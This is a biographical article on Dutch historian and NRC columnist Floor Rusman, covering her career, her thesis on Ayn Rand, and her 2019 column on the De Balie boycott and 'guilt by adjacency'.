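# Floor Rusman, journalist and columnist at the Dutch newspaper NRC

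## Who is Floor Rusman, and what has she done at NRC?

Floor Rusman is a Dutch historian and journalist who writes columns for NRC, a national daily in the Netherlands. Her latest column with a confirmed date, *Nederland een rechts land? Niet per se* ("The Netherlands a right-wing country? Not necessarily"), appeared on 24 October 2025. She has also worked as an editor, first at NRC's sister newspaper nrc.next and later at NRC.

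NRC began in 1970 as NRC Handelsblad, when two older papers merged. *Het succes van een kwaliteitskrant* ("The success of a quality newspaper"), a 2012 Leiden dissertation by Regina van der Hoeven, examines its founding. nrc.next was its morning edition, aimed at young, highly educated readers, according to a biography of the former editor-in-chief Rob Wijnberg on the website Vijfde Macht. The biography gives nrc.next a paid circulation of over 80,000 and a daily reach of 375,000 under Wijnberg, but it's a promotional text and the figures may be exaggerated.

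NRC Handelsblad and nrc.next had separate editorial staffs until 2015, when René Moerland, who later became editor-in-chief, led an overhaul of nrc.next and merged the two staffs, as the trade publication INCT reported in *René Moerland nieuwe hoofdredacteur NRC Media* (2019). Both titles continued after the merger, and Moerland's appointment in June 2019 covered both papers and the website nrc.nl.

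Rusman was both a *redacteur* and a columnist at once at NRC. The English word "editor" suggests more authority than *redacteur* does in Dutch. A *redacteur* is any member of a newspaper's editorial staff, and may write articles, edit other people's or do both. A columnist writes a regular signed opinion piece that expresses her own views, not the newspaper's.

According to a short description by the Dutch public broadcaster VPRO in *De nachtcorrespondent* ("The night correspondent"), Rusman trained as a historian and *studeerde af op* ("graduated on") the work of the Russian-American novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand, which normally means that she wrote her final thesis about it. The thesis title, the university and the year of her degree are undocumented.

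Rand (1905–1982) lived through the Russian Revolution and the civil war, and opposed communism and socialism for the rest of her life. In *Ayn Rand*, van der Vossen describes her best-known novels, *The Fountainhead* (1943) and *Atlas Shrugged* (1957), as landmark defences of capitalism. According to the Holland Festival's profile *Ayn Rand*, she taught that people should pursue their own interests, and she rejected altruism in favour of the absolute freedom of the individual.

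Rusman's study of Rand led to a public appearance at Felix Meritis, a cultural centre on the Keizersgracht in Amsterdam, where she was one of the people on stage at an evening about Rand. VPRO's reporter Anton de Goede interviewed her afterwards. VPRO's description is undated, but Boekenkrant's event listing *Ayn Rand* has Rusman speaking about Rand at Felix&FOAM, Keizersgracht 324, on 1 September 2014. The speaker, subject and venue match, and VPRO refers to the event as having taken place that past evening, so the interview very probably dates from the same night or the following day.

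Rusman gave a talk at an evening on Ayn Rand that Toneelgroep Amsterdam organised with the John Adams Institute. The event accompanied the company's stage version of *The Fountainhead*, which Ivo van Hove had directed for the Holland Festival. The other speakers were James Kennedy and Robert van Dortmond, according to the John Adams Institute's *Ayn Rand*. The programme also included readings by two of the company's actors, an interview with its dramaturge and scenes from King Vidor's 1949 film of the novel. The organisers wanted to discuss Rand's influence on politics in Europe as well as in the United States, where the Tea Party movement had made her popular again. The institute noted that many people in the Netherlands regarded her ideas as extreme right-wing, but that artists found inspiration in her emphasis on authenticity and integrity.

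In the interview, VPRO also introduced Rusman as "redacteur en columnist" (editor and columnist) at nrc.next, so she held both roles by about September 2014, a year before the two staffs merged. This is the earliest approximate date for her work at the newspaper, though she may have started well before then. How she came into journalism and when her column began are undocumented.

On 12 June 2018, NRC Handelsblad published an interview with Maria Grever, a historian at Erasmus University Rotterdam, under a headline about whether the Canon of the Netherlands, an official selection of topics in Dutch history, had a glass ceiling. The university's list of media appearances credits "F Rusman" alongside Grever. This is probably Floor Rusman, since the newspaper and subject both fit, but the list gives only an initial.

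By 25 April 2019 she was an editor at NRC ("redacteur van NRC"), according to the author note under her column of that day, *Weer een hoofdstuk in de cultuuroorlog* ("Another chapter in the culture war"). Her description had changed from nrc.next to NRC, but she may not have applied for a new job. The 2015 merger had put the nrc.next staff in the same newsroom as everyone else, which could by itself explain the change.

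Rusman was still writing for NRC in 2025. The newspaper published her column *Het brandmerken van Israëlkritiek* (2025) ("The branding of criticism of Israel") on 4 July, her piece "ChatGPT ontneemt ons het denken" ("ChatGPT takes thinking away from us") on 23 August, and the column on whether the Netherlands is a right-wing country on 24 October. Two legal scholars, van Laarhoven and van Vugt (2025), quoted the ChatGPT piece in *GenAI aan rechtenfaculteiten*, an article in the law journal *Nederlands Juristenblad* that argued for a presumption against generative AI in law faculties.

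These pieces show that she was a columnist in 2025, but not whether she was also still on the editorial staff. Her position in late 2026 is undocumented.

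## What does she write about in her columns?

Rusman's known columns are about politics and public debate. The best documented is *Weer een hoofdstuk in de cultuuroorlog*, from April 2019, about a boycott of De Balie, a debating centre in Amsterdam.

That Monday the Egyptian-American feminist Mona Eltahawy had announced on Twitter that she was cancelling an appearance at De Balie because of a debate on Muslim extremism held there two years earlier. In Rusman's account, the debate got out of hand when an audience member asked about deporting "beroepsmoslims" ("professional Muslims"). Paul Cliteur, one of the panellists, replied that he was a *poezelaar* (roughly, a softie) and wouldn't be quick to resort to such extreme measures. Some anti-racism activists had boycotted De Balie ever since.

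Rusman doesn't spell out the activists' reasons, but she links to an NRC news report of 23 April that gives Eltahawy's reason as the dehumanisation of Muslims. The objection is easy to understand, since an audience member had raised the deportation of a group of Muslims and Cliteur's answer, taken literally, left it open as a last resort.

Rusman starts with De Balie's defenders, several of whom had said that freedom of expression was at stake. She found this rather weak, because Eltahawy wasn't denying anyone the freedom to speak. De Balie had defended the debate in 2017 on the grounds that ideas shouldn't disappear behind closed doors. Rusman called this somewhat naive because, in her view, a debating centre doesn't only show or hide ideas, but also helps to create them and make them acceptable subjects of discussion.

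This is quite a large concession to the boycotters, since a venue with that kind of influence has some responsibility for what it puts on. But the support for the cancellation surprised Rusman more. Eltahawy's supporters seemed to think that a debating centre could control everything said on its premises, and would want to. Some also questioned De Balie's motives, pointing out that its director, Yoeri Albrecht, chaired Vereniging Veronica, an association that had owned shares in the right-wing outlet The Post Online until recently.

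Rusman explains this reaction with the American writer Meghan Daum's phrase "guilt by adjacency". Daum complains that people are increasingly condemned for having been near someone objectionable, for example by posing for a photo with them, giving them a platform or appearing on the same talk show. Rusman calls such a person *fout*, in quotation marks. The word means "wrong", but the Dutch also use it for people who collaborated with the German occupiers in the Second World War, so it can be a much heavier accusation than the English word.

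Her American example is Christina Sommers, whom the feminist Roxane Gay called "white supremacy adjacent" for touring with the right-wing provocateur Milo Yiannopoulos. Her Dutch example is Zihni Özdil, then an MP for the green party GroenLinks. Two days after Eltahawy's announcement, Rusman saw that Özdil had tweeted a photo of himself laughing with Sid Lukkassen, a right-wing researcher. Some Twitter users responded with vomiting emojis and called Özdil a "racistenknuffelaartje" ("little racist-hugger").

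Daum's phrase fits some of these cases better than others. Özdil had only posed for a photo, and Albrecht was linked to The Post Online through an association that no longer held the shares. Sommers had gone on tour with Yiannopoulos, which takes much more cooperation. De Balie had hosted the 2017 debate, so a critic could object to its choice of panel or its handling of the question about deportation without relying on adjacency. Rusman attributes the adjacency argument to some of Eltahawy's defenders, not to Eltahawy herself, but she never directly answers the complaint about dehumanisation.

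She ends with a conference on multiculturalism in Berlin, which was due to begin on the day the column appeared. Cliteur, by then a prominent member of the right-wing party Forum voor Democratie, was to share the stage with Tariq Modood, an advocate of multiculturalism. Rusman writes that, by the logic of adjacency, Modood and the other left-wing participants were now "Forum voor Democratie-adjacent". She was glad this hadn't put them off, because the programme would have been much less exciting without them. The example is a good argument against the idea that sharing a platform means sharing an opinion, but a weaker one against Eltahawy, who could accept that Modood was right to go to Berlin and still not want to speak at De Balie herself.

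The column is also a comic travel story. Rusman followed the row on her phone on the way back from Belgium, in a sweltering train where an Italian boy spent an hour chanting ice-cream flavours. It was a public holiday, and she wondered whether the people arguing had nothing better to do. Everyone had taken sides before she reached the Dutch border. She read about Özdil on another train, to Berlin, which is how she brings in the conference. She mostly jokes about the row, though she also spent her own day off reading about it. It is hard to tell from one column whether she usually argues this way, faulting both sides before she settles on her main target.

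Rusman's 2025 columns are known mainly by their titles. Her July column was about the "branding" of criticism of Israel. In October, five days before the general election on the 29th, she questioned whether the Netherlands is a right-wing country. Her arguments in both columns are undocumented, as are any published replies.

Her only known piece on AI is "ChatGPT ontneemt ons het denken", from August 2025. The headline is critical of ChatGPT, but her reasons are undocumented. One piece doesn't show that she has shifted towards writing about technology, and it may not have been her first on the subject.
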